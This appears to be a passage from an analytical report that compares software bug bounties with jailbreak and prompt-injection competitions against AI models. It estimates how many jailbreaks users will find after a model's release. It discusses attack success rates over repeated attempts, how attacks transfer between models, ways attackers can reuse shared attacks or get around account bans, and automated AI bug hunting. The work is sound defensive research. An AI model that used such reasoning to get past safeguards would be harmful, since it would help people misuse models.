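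A better comparison is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives such figures from a Gray Swan benchmark. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Repetition therefore has diminishing returns, as it would if some targets were much harder than others.

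Each tenfold increase in attempts added about 29 percentage points, which closely fits the logarithmic growth in the fuzzing experiments. But there are only three data points, all for one model, and the trend cannot continue past 100%. Repeated attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol also succeeded less often than independent attempts would. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates of 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% within 15, while independent attempts would reach 38%.

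Such figures are not available for every model. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic published success rates for 1 to 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI and Google published none for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

These results concern the number of attempts. There is no comparable evidence for the number of participants, because none of the competitions varied it while keeping the models and scenarios the same. The agent competition had 4.3 times as many participants as the injection competition and 7.2 times as many successes, which gives an exponent of 1.35. That is higher than the 1.10 Maillart and colleagues found for HackerOne, but it is even weaker evidence of the effect of adding participants, because the two competitions had different models, scenarios and definitions of success.

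A different kind of searcher can also change the curve. An automated attacker trained by OpenAI succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a replica of the injection competition, compared with 13% for human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

### Response to rewards

No one has measured a price elasticity for jailbreaks. Prize money in the agent competition was also 4.3 times as high as in the injection competition. The calculation that gave an exponent of 1.35 for participants would therefore give an elasticity of 1.35 for money, and neither number is a credible estimate.

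Competition prizes also work differently from bounties. Gray Swan paid for leaderboard positions, speed and first successes, and only 161 people in the agent competition won anything. The prize pool averaged about $2.76 per success, but a participant could not expect to earn that amount by finding one more. Estimating elasticity would require the payment per jailbreak to change while the model and safeguards stayed the same.

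Anecdotal evidence suggests money is only part of the motivation. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who began attacking models for fun. He took part in more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges in almost a year and earned about $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. Sridhar and Ng concluded something similar about software researchers, but an engineer profiled in a magazine is unlikely to be typical.

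### Early peak and long tail

The competitions provide almost no evidence on whether findings peak early and then decline slowly. The agent competition lasted a month, and Gray Swan added new scenarios each week, which would keep successes coming even if participants were exhausting the old ones. The injection paper plots successes by number of attempts, not by date. The winners of Anthropic's public demonstration came late in the week rather than early, but there were too few of them to establish a pattern.

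The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the injection competition in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. These rounds could eventually produce a discovery curve if Gray Swan keeps at least one model and one set of scenarios the same in every round. Otherwise, a change in the success rate could reflect better attackers, a more robust model or harder scenarios.

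### Prolific participants and overlap

There is much stronger evidence that a few people make most of the finds. In the injection competition, the 50 most active participants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of attempts, entries and successes. Activity was less concentrated on HackerOne as a whole, where a rough estimate has 9% of researchers contributing about 60% of findings, although that estimate covers only successful researchers.

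A small share of the 464 participants produced so much of the activity that the record is closer to a sample of 50 people, and losing a few of the best could change the outcome considerably.

The leaderboard for the agent competition probably understates the ability of its best participants. Each of the top five had exactly 924 unique successes, which equals 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models, so they may have broken every combination that counted. The person in tenth place had 835, or 90% as many.

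If 924 was indeed the maximum, at least five people succeeded in every one of those combinations, so no combination had only one finder. In a software program, that much overlap would suggest that few easy flaws were left. But the five people could have used five different attacks on the same scenario, and repairing the model against one might have left it open to the other four.

The overlap looks much smaller when attacks are compared by wording. Dziemian and colleagues describe five groups of similar attacks that worked across several scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single participant, and the fifth came from nine. They warn that participants may have arrived at similar attacks because they knew the same published techniques. The result covers only five groups, chosen because they worked widely, so it cannot replace a rediscovery rate, which neither paper gives.

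### Attacks that work on other models

An attack that works on one model often works on others, especially if it first succeeded against a robust one. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model in this test, but only 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus 4.5.

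Zou and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the agent competition, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. CAISI, the US government body that helped analyse the injection data, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the most widely effective attacks exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions.

So a bounty on a robust model can reveal flaws in many weaker ones. But a developer whose model resists thousands of attacks collected from weaker models has learned little about how well it would resist people who attack it directly.

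### Random outputs

Software and AI models differ in several ways that affect how far the bounty evidence applies. The software evidence is too optimistic if it leads someone to expect fewer later failures than will occur, and too pessimistic if it leads them to expect more.

One difference from software is that the same input to an AI model can produce different outputs. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the models the attacks had originally beaten, many failed. Even on Claude and GPT models, up to half failed. In a 2025 challenge with more than 800 participants and nearly 330,000 attempts, the security company Pangea found that a failed input could also succeed later without any change, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

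This means the software evidence overstates how safe an input is after researchers have tried it without success. If a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts and ten researchers each try it once, there is an 82% chance that all of them fail. A user who tries it a hundred times has an 87% chance of at least one success. Software flaws can also be intermittent, but most reported ones can be triggered every time once a researcher has found the right steps.

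Randomness can also make a count of successes too pessimistic about a model's security, since some recorded jailbreaks are lucky results that few people could repeat. Running each entry several times would separate these from reliable attacks. Dziemian and colleagues say the number of attacks made this impractical during the competition.

### Repairs and new models

Retraining a model can weaken a whole family of attacks, whereas a software patch normally removes only one flaw. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that one strategy fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained its intervening models on attacks from its automated system. The software evidence is too pessimistic in this respect, because AI developers do not have to find and repair every variation of an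 attack separately.

The comparison with software overstates how complete the repair is. A patched software flaw is usually gone, whereas a jailbreak that works 5% of the time is still available to anyone willing to retry. Retraining could also make an attack work again after an earlier version had blocked it. Measuring how often this happens would require repeatedly testing the same attacks on a long series of versions, which the competition didn't do. Dziemian and colleagues tested only one newer version of a model from the competition, Gemini 3 Pro. The collected attacks worked on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

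That comparison also shows that many old attacks stop working on a new model, but some survive. The size of the change varies widely between releases. In the July 2026 figures from Schneier on Security, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than its predecessor, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8%.

AI models also change much faster than a system like OpenBSD, most of whose code stayed the same for years. Relying on the software evidence could therefore make a new model seem safer than it is, because even after years of bounties on earlier models, nobody has yet searched for weaknesses that the new training introduced. It could also make the new model seem less safe than it is, because some of the jailbreaks known from an old model may no longer work.

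### Little training needed to try

Finding a memory error in a browser takes specialist knowledge, but anyone who can write a message can attempt a jailbreak. Gray Swan (2026) says its community has more than 23,000 people. A much larger share of users can therefore look for flaws in an AI model than in a browser, so software bounties underestimate how many people will do so after a model's release.

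The additional searchers may find less than their number suggests, given that 50 people produced 88% of the successes in the injection competition. But others can reuse the attacks that skilled people find. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the agent competition and tested them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. Someone who had a collection of working attacks could therefore have succeeded with very little skill by trying several of them.

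## Counting automated searchers

A researcher who runs AI agents can do far more searching than one person's working hours allow, so a head count is even less useful here than in the attack competitions. XBOW sells an AI system that attacks websites on their owners' behalf. Sequoia Capital's podcast *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* reports that the system finished a task in 28 minutes that took an experienced human tester 40 hours, which makes it about 86 times as fast. The claim comes from the company and its investor, but even a tenth of that speed would let one account do the work of several people.

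Counting each agent as a person would cause the opposite error, because agents built on the same model share the same training and may all miss the same flaws.

### Copies with the same blind spots

The detection model can show how much this matters. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, 70 of which an agent can never find. Each run has a 1/15 chance of finding each of the other 30, so a run finds two flaws on average. Suppose also that each person does as well as one run of the agent, but that the 70 flaws a person can never find are chosen at random for each person.

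| Searchers | Flaws found by copies of one agent | Flaws found by varied people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 86.7 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 100.0 |

A hundred copies find about a third as many flaws as a hundred varied people, and another 900 copies add nothing. With ten searchers the gap is still small, so the problem would be hard to see in an early record. Duplicates would hide it further, because after a hundred runs the copies have found each of their 30 flaws almost seven times on average, and Chao's formula would give an estimate of about zero unseen flaws.

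Variety among the agents recovers much of the loss. If ten agents have independent blind spots and each runs ten times, the same hundred runs find about 80 flaws. Real models probably share some blind spots because developers train them on similar data, so the gain would be smaller. Different instructions can also send copies of one model to different parts of the code.

Some evidence that automated searchers overlap comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on most phones, cars and servers. Its founder, Stenberg (2026), says in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every security report now involves AI and that the project easily gets very detailed duplicates, of a kind people would not have written. He gives no duplicate rate. He adds in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that whenever curl announces new flaws, many researchers give the announcements to their models and look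 for similar mistakes. Hundreds of agents may then be searching the same few files.

### XBOW on HackerOne

In 2025, XBOW's system became the first automated tester to reach the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says that it submitted nearly 1,060 reports and gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
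| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

Programs had ruled on 886 reports, accepting 49% as valid and marking 23% as duplicates. This contradicts the post's claim that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Although the programs made these rulings, the totals come from XBOW. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a much lower figure, 285 vulnerabilities. It isn't an independent check either, because the NYU professor it quotes leads XBOW.

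The severity figures are harder to use. XBOW says program owners rated its submissions from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so a third were high or critical. But these ratings total 885, more than twice the number of reports that programs had accepted, so they must include many reports that were duplicates, invalid or still undecided.

XBOW also searched widely rather than deeply. It scored potential targets, grouped near-identical websites to avoid repeating work, and could scan thousands of sites at once. Most of its triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs, which accept reports but usually pay nothing, so it probably had less competition there. XBOW's total, like Wooyun's, is therefore weak evidence about any one well-searched system.

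People also did some of the work labelled "autonomous". XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules on automated tools, and they helped interpret each program's scope. The post gives no hours, compute or costs, so readers can't calculate a cost per find from it. In August 2025, XBOW stopped competing on the leaderboard to focus on testing customers' software before release (XBOW, 2025).

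### From poor reports to too many good ones

AI also made it easy to write a plausible report of a flaw that does not exist. The curl project had run a bounty with HackerOne since April 2019, and junk reports became a serious burden during 2025. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the program would stop on 31 January 2026. But some AI-assisted reports were already good. Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, cites an interview in which Stenberg said he knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections.

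The junk largely disappeared, but when curl returned to HackerOne in March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, back at or above its 2024 level. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* describes a typical week, with seven reports, one of them confirmed. By late May, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

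Better tools made searching curl for bugs so much easier that the loss of the reward hardly mattered. Comparing only curl's rewards with its reports would therefore wrongly suggest that paying researchers reduces findings. Any elasticity estimated across 2025 and 2026 will have this problem unless it also accounts for the improvement in tools.

The many good reports have been harder to handle than the junk because someone has to check and repair each flaw. Stenberg wrote in May that he spent almost all his days on the reports. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to submit low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, hoping that more people will help. Public reporting gives attackers a little more time to exploit the flaws, a risk Stenberg accepts for minor ones.

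The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that paid for flaws found in open-source software, faced the same shortage of people to fix them. It gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, paused new submissions on 27 March because AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The pause spread to projects that depended on the fund, including Node.js, which announced the suspension of its bounty in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. The fund was still closed in late May, according to a press report carried by Blizine (2026).

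Google's policy is less clear. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), relying on another outlet, reports that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March. The change may have applied to only some of its programs. Root.cz's *Chrome díky AI opravil přes tisíc bezpečnostních chyb ve dvou vydáních* (2026), a Czech news report, says that Chrome's bounty program received more reports in March than in all of 2025. Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed a total of 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google found most of these bugs itself with AI.

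Like Mozilla's new rule on test cases, these closures and rule changes broke the continuity of the bounty record just when the searchers changed. An understaffed program that stays open has a less obvious version of the problem, because how fast its staff can check reports limits how many it counts as valid.

### The Firefox finds

Firefox has the most detailed public record of AI searching old software. Mozilla first worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released to only a few organisations. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that this model found.

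Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the method. Mozilla built a harness, which is software that gives a model instructions and tools, on top of its existing fuzzing system. It ran many copies in parallel, each looking for bugs in one file. The model had to write and run a test case that triggered the suspected bug, which removed most of the false alarms that had made earlier experiments impractical. Mozilla then compared the results with known bugs to remove duplicates, but the post doesn't give the number of duplicates.

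Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It generally assigns a high rating based on the type of crash, without building an exploit, and an attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over the browser. Mozilla reserves "critical" for bugs that are already public or in use by attackers, so the absence of critical ratings is not evidence that the bugs were less dangerous.

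In total, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, more than the total for a normal month in 2025. Mozilla's staff found 111 in addition to the 271, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models in the same harness and a third with other techniques such as fuzzing.

Six months later, searchers were still finding vulnerabilities. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, counts 167 vulnerabilities in the security bulletin for Firefox 159. Of these, 108 were high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low. Mozilla's team had found 102, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24.

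Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group the memory bugs its own staff found under a single entry in the public catalogue, and now publishes an entry for each bug. The number of entries would therefore have risen even if the number of bugs had not. April's total of 423 fixes counts individual bugs, so it is a fairer comparison for Firefox 159. That version came two weeks after Firefox 158 and had 167 fixes, or about 84 a week, against 99 a week in April. The share of high-severity bugs was nearly the same, at 65% in Firefox 159 and 66% among the 271.

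This is only one release, and the search had probably grown in the meantime. OpenAI's security agent, which found 34 of the 41 bugs credited to the company, did not appear in the bulletin for Firefox 158. A steady yield from a growing search would still mean diminishing returns. But nobody can tell how much the search grew without compute figures.

### Exhausted code or better searchers

Automation could find the easy flaws sooner, so the discovery curve would flatten earlier. It could also find flaws that people had missed for years, which would suggest that past declines in findings came at least partly from the limits of the searchers.

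Firefox is strong evidence that automated searchers can find flaws that earlier searchers missed. Mozilla's published examples include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, both present when Shi and colleagues concluded that the browser was becoming less vulnerable. Another was in code that internal and external researchers had fuzzed extensively. Mozilla selected the examples somewhat arbitrarily and gives an age for only these two, so the proportion of old flaws among the 271 is uncertain. But fixes rose from a steady 20 to 30 a month to 423, far too suddenly for new code to explain most of the increase.

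The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The limit had been the amount of skilled attention available to look for them. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model, because Mozilla says it greatly improved its own techniques over the same period.

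At first, curl looked more like a project that was running out of bugs to find. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a later scan, in May, of 178,000 lines of code with Mythos Preview. The scan's report claimed five confirmed vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, because there had been many more easy ones when the first tools were used, but he still expected more to be found.

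By November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's OSS-Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects, found a high-severity flaw in how curl handles HTTP/2 uploads. In rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. The May scan had covered HTTP/2 and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't say when the flaw entered the code, so it may have been newer than that scan. If it was already there, the scan missed one of curl's worst flaws in years, despite using one of the strongest available models.

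In November, OSS-Scanner sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The confirmed share of 11% was below the year's average, which may mean the more serious flaws were running out. But part of the drop came from curl having raised its threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

Both effects are probably present. A new model or method exposes a group of flaws, yields fall as searchers exhaust that group, and the next improvement exposes another. In the example with 100 flaws, after the first agent had stopped finding new ones, a hundred copies of a second agent with independent blind spots would find 21 that the first had missed. A decline under one generation of tools is therefore weak evidence about what the next will find. The Next Web also reports that Firefox's technology chief, Bobby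 Holley, thinks defects are finite and defenders can finally find them all, but neither record yet shows a project reaching that point.

Different searchers also still find different bugs. None of OpenAI's 41 bugs in Firefox 159 was an escape from the browser's sandbox, the barrier that contains a compromised web page. Mozilla's team found 12 of the release's 13 escapes. If all the finders had drawn at random from the same 167 bugs, OpenAI would have had about a 2% chance of finding no escapes. The difference may come from the instructions as much as from the models, since Mozilla specifically asked for sandbox escapes in its first experiments.

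### What to record instead of a head count

People and agents differ in too many ways for any single number to replace the head count, but four measures together would cover most of what matters.

| Measure | What to record | Weakness when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Every run, including those that found nothing | One attempt may be a single prompt or a day's work |
| Compute | Tokens or processor hours, and the model's version | A better model finds more with the same compute |
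| Distinct methods | Models, harnesses, instructions and targets | Methods with different names may search alike |
| Human hours | Time spent on setup, guidance and checking | An expert's hour may be worth many of a beginner's |

One clear advantage of automated searching is that software can log its failures. Mozilla's staff saw in the logs many attempts by a model to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that researchers had used before. All of them failed because Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser. A bounty record would not show that anyone had tested this defence.

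An organisation can use overlap to test whether two methods really differ. In the example, two sets of ten runs by the same agent would each find about 15 flaws and have 7.5 in common. The capture-recapture formula then gives a total of 30, which counts only the flaws that agent can reach. Two sets from agents with independent blind spots would have just 2.2 in common, and the formula would give the true total of 100. An organisation should run each method at least twice and compare the overlap within methods with the overlap between them. A much larger overlap within methods suggests blind spots that more copies won't fix.

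Human hours should include the time spent checking reports and repairing flaws. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and curl's maintainers worked through the 45 claims from OSS-Scanner over several days. Recording when each report arrived and when someone reached a verdict would make it possible to tell whether a low count of confirmed flaws means that few flaws were left to find or that too few people were available to check the reports.

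For most software, the organisation can't observe any of this directly, because researchers search on their own machines. Stenberg says that reporters rarely name the model they used and that the curl team doesn't really care. A report form could ask for the model, the approximate spending and the hours worked, but it would miss people who found nothing. A developer running a jailbreak bounty can log each account's queries and failures, because every attempt on its model passes through its own servers. It only needs to ask participants about their tools, their time and the compute they used elsewhere.

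## Estimating what users will find after release

A developer that has finished a jailbreak bounty wants to know what users will find once the model is public. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Define the failure to count.
2. Measure the bounty's search effort in a unit that also makes sense for users.
3. Estimate the rate of failures per unit of effort, with its uncertainty.
4. Estimate how much effort users will spend.
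5. Adjust for differences between the bounty and the release.

The third step is simple arithmetic. The last two are mostly judgement, and they can easily change the answer tenfold.

### Defining the failure and measuring the effort

The definition of a jailbreak has to be the same before and after release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. That is harder to achieve than getting answers to eight or ten fixed questions, so finding none is weak evidence about narrower failures. A broad definition gives attackers many more ways to succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful intents in ten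 categories. A bounty on cyberattacks would cover only part of that range.

In cybersecurity, a developer must also decide which requests count. Anthropic sorts them into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, low-risk work of the same kind, and benign tasks such as debugging. Its filters block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. A prompt that gets one of these requests through has bypassed the filter but gives an attacker little help. If a developer counts such cases after release but not during the bounty, the bounty will seem to have missed more than it did.

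A jailbreak's severity rating also depends on when it is rated. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw, would have been severe in December 2021, when the flaw was made public, but would get the lowest rating today because every scanner now detects it.

Effort can reasonably be measured in hours of active search, since these apply to both researchers and users. Attempts are easier to log, but they are harder to compare because researchers can make them much faster than most users. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that researchers in Fable 5's public bounty made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. Few users typing by hand would keep up that rate of 100 an hour.

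An estimate of what users will find should count only the hours spent testing the released system. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports thousands of hours of safeguard testing in total before launch. But SC Media reports that two outside teams tested the safeguards on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, one of them using an earlier version. Including their hours would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

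### The rule of three

Suppose that failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in H hours is e^(−λH). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λH) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/H ≈ 3/H.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/H, participants would have found something in H hours more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/H also depends on what was known about the system beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

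If users later search for U comparable hours, the bound on their expected number of finds is 3U/H, where H is the number of hours spent on the bounty. Keeping that bound below one would take a bounty with more than three times as many hours as all users together. Real bounties are usually much smaller than that, so users may still find something even if the bounty found nothing.

### A worked release

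All the inputs in this example are hypothetical. Researchers in a bounty program spend 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and find none. The developer then releases the model to 100 million people, and one in 10,000 of them spends five hours seriously trying to find one. That makes 10,000 people and a total of 50,000 hours. This example assumes for now that an hour of a user's time is as productive as an hour of a researcher's.

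The upper bound is one find per 1,000 hours, so users could make up to 50 finds in 50,000 hours. A second calculation gives about the same limit without estimating a rate. If 52 finds were scattered at random over the combined 53,000 hours, the chance that none fell within the bounty's 3,000 hours would be (50/53)^52, or just under 5%.

The true rate could be far below the bound and still lead to finds after release.

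| True rate | Chance that the bounty finds nothing | Expected finds by users | Chance that users find at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 5% | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 1 per 5,000 hours | 55% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 1 per 20,000 hours | 86% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 97% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 99.7% | 0.05 | 5% |

At a rate of one jailbreak per 20,000 hours, the bounty would have found nothing 86% of the time, yet users would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The bounty is also little help in distinguishing this rate from one per million hours, because it would probably find nothing at either rate.

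Now suppose that the bounty finds one universal jailbreak. The best single estimate is one per 3,000 hours, or about 17 finds by users. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of finding one or none is 5%:

e^(−λH)(1 + λH) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 4.74/H.

The upper bound is then one find per 632 hours, or 79 finds by users. The bounty's single find also gives a lower bound of one per 58,000 hours, or 0.9 expected finds by users. At that rate, the bounty would have had only a 5% chance of finding anything. The find raises the upper bound by about 60%, but its main effect is to make a rate close to zero implausible.

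After the developer repairs the jailbreak that the bounty found, searchers will still find new flaws at a rate of roughly one per 3,000 hours. By the same Good-Turing reasoning that applies to duplicate reports, this rate is approximately the number of flaws with exactly one finder, divided by the hours of search. The repair doesn't lower the estimate, because one hard-to-find flaw suggests that there are others like it. Going back to the calculation for no finds would therefore be too optimistic.

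These expected numbers include repeat finds. If the model had only one weakness, all 50 finds could be the same jailbreak, and fixing it after the first find would prevent the other 49. Repeats don't affect the chance that users find at least one jailbreak, so that chance is often the more useful figure to report.

### Whether the rate stays constant

The simplest way to check whether the rate of finds changed is to split the bounty's hours into two halves and compare the finds in each. If no one found a universal jailbreak, any partial successes can be compared instead. If seven of eight partial jailbreaks came in the second half, the rate probably rose, since a split at least that uneven in that direction would happen 3.5% of the time if the rate were constant. Fable 5's public bounty had two partial successes, which is too few for this test.

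A more serious problem arises when each participant spends too little time to find a jailbreak. Participants in Anthropic's first program averaged only about 26 hours each, while the universal jailbreaks found in its later programs took an average of 27 hours on one system and 100 on the next. Suppose every universal jailbreak takes one person at least 40 hours to develop. A bounty in which 150 people spend 20 hours each will then find none, however many exist, while one in which 30 people spend 100 hours each may find several. Each bounty totals 3,000 hours, so if neither finds any, the rule of three gives the same bound for both. But the developer can learn much about users only from the second, because users have no deadline.

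Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how results can build up over time. According to SC Media, AISI developed a Fable 5 jailbreak in a few hours that worked on single requests for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the approach to harmful actions over several steps but had not completed a long attack. Anthropic reports from its wider work with AISI and CAISI that sustained testing lets outside teams learn a system well and find more complex vulnerabilities.

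The rate of new finds can also fall as easy routes run out. Suppose the number of distinct finds grows with the logarithm of the hours, as in the fuzzing experiments, and the bounty made its only find between hour 300 and hour 3,000. Users' 50,000 hours would add about 1.2 finds instead of 17. This argument is weaker after a bounty that found nothing, because nobody has used up any of the routes yet and the decline would begin only with the users' own first finds.

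After release, experience with the filters, shared methods, better tools and a more varied crowd all push the rate up. Fable 5 also notifies users whenever its filters have redirected a request to Opus 4.8, so attackers know at once which wording failed. The government testers could see the filters' scores directly, which Anthropic says sped up their work, so this simpler signal probably helps attackers too.

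### How users differ from bounty researchers

Developers choose researchers partly for their skill, so an average user probably finds less per hour than a researcher does. If users find a tenth as much, the 50,000 hours in the example are equivalent to 5,000 researcher hours. The upper bound then falls from 50 finds to 5, and if the true rate is one find per 20,000 researcher hours, the chance of at least one find falls from 92% to 22%.

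But an average can hide a small group that does most of the effective searching. If 100 of the 10,000 people are as skilled as bounty researchers and spend 100 hours each, they alone contribute 10,000 hours of searching comparable to that of bounty researchers. Estimating how many such people there are and how long they will keep searching is therefore more useful than refining the estimate of how many users try once or twice.

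The most skilled searchers may also be outside the bounty. Fable 5's public bounty produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks in about 1,000 hours, or one per 500 hours. At that rate, a single tester would have had a 1% chance of finding one in five hours, and ten testers working at once would have had a 10% chance. But AISI found its first jailbreak within a few hours. AISI warns that its testing time does not measure how robust the safeguards are and cannot be compared with the times from its tests of other systems. Its jailbreak may also meet a different definition from the bounty's two. Even so, the gap is large enough to doubt that one group's hourly rate predicts another's.

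Rewards affect which failures people look for. A researcher who doubts that a universal jailbreak exists may stop after a day, because an unsuccessful search usually earns nothing. Users may instead be motivated by status, amusement or crime. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around Fable 5's safeguards. A criminal with one target may need only a narrow jailbreak, so a bounty that pays only for universal ones could attract plenty of effort and still reveal little about the narrow ones.

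Account bans reduce users' effective effort. If a developer closes accounts after 200 blocked requests, an attacker who makes 100 attempts an hour, nearly all of them blocked, would lose an account about every two hours. That would discourage most casual users, but a determined attacker could open new accounts or develop the jailbreak on a different model first. If the bounty exempts participants from bans, an hour of their work is more productive than an hour of a user's, and the developer should lower its estimate of what users will find.

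These adjustments multiply. Suppose a user's hour is worth between a tenth of a researcher's hour and a full one, and shared methods and better tools multiply the rate by 1 to 3. The expected number of finds is then between 0.1 and 3 times the original figure. If the true rate is one find per 20,000 hours, the expected number is between 0.25 and 7.5, and the chance of at least one find is between 22% and almost 100%. Because this range is so wide, the developer should plan for a jailbreak after release even if the bounty found none.

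The estimate stops applying when the developer changes the safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and later rewrote the filter's constitution to allow more harmless uses. The *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, says that the model allows users at all access levels to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Each change may make the system easier or harder to jailbreak, and the developer needs a new search to find out which.

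### One jailbreak that many people use

Whether users share a jailbreak can matter more than how many users find one. If 50 users each find a jailbreak, keep it private and use it ten times, they get 500 harmful answers in total. But if one user posts a jailbreak online and 2,000 people use it ten times a day, they get 20,000 harmful answers every day.

The chance of this depends on both the number of finds and how often people share them. If users are expected to make m finds and share each with probability s, the chance that they share at least one is

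1 − e^(−ms).

If s is 5%, the chance of a shared jailbreak is 12% with 2.5 expected finds and 92% with 50. The rate of discovery therefore matters even if a single shared jailbreak does most of the harm.

Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this. A technique gets the maximum score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A jailbreak can therefore become more severe when someone posts it, even though it works the same as before.

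The usual reply is that developers can detect and repair a jailbreak before many people use it. Anthropic does not claim it can prevent every universal jailbreak in Fable 5. It aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough to find that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps data from the model for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks, and is creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. In the example, repairing the posted jailbreak after six hours would limit it to 5,000 harmful answers, compared with 140,000 after a week.

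This argument is strong for jailbreaks that spread in public, because the developer can see the same posts as everyone else. It is weaker when a small group shares a jailbreak privately and uses it too rarely to stand out. The 30-day limit may also prevent the developer from tracing earlier uses.

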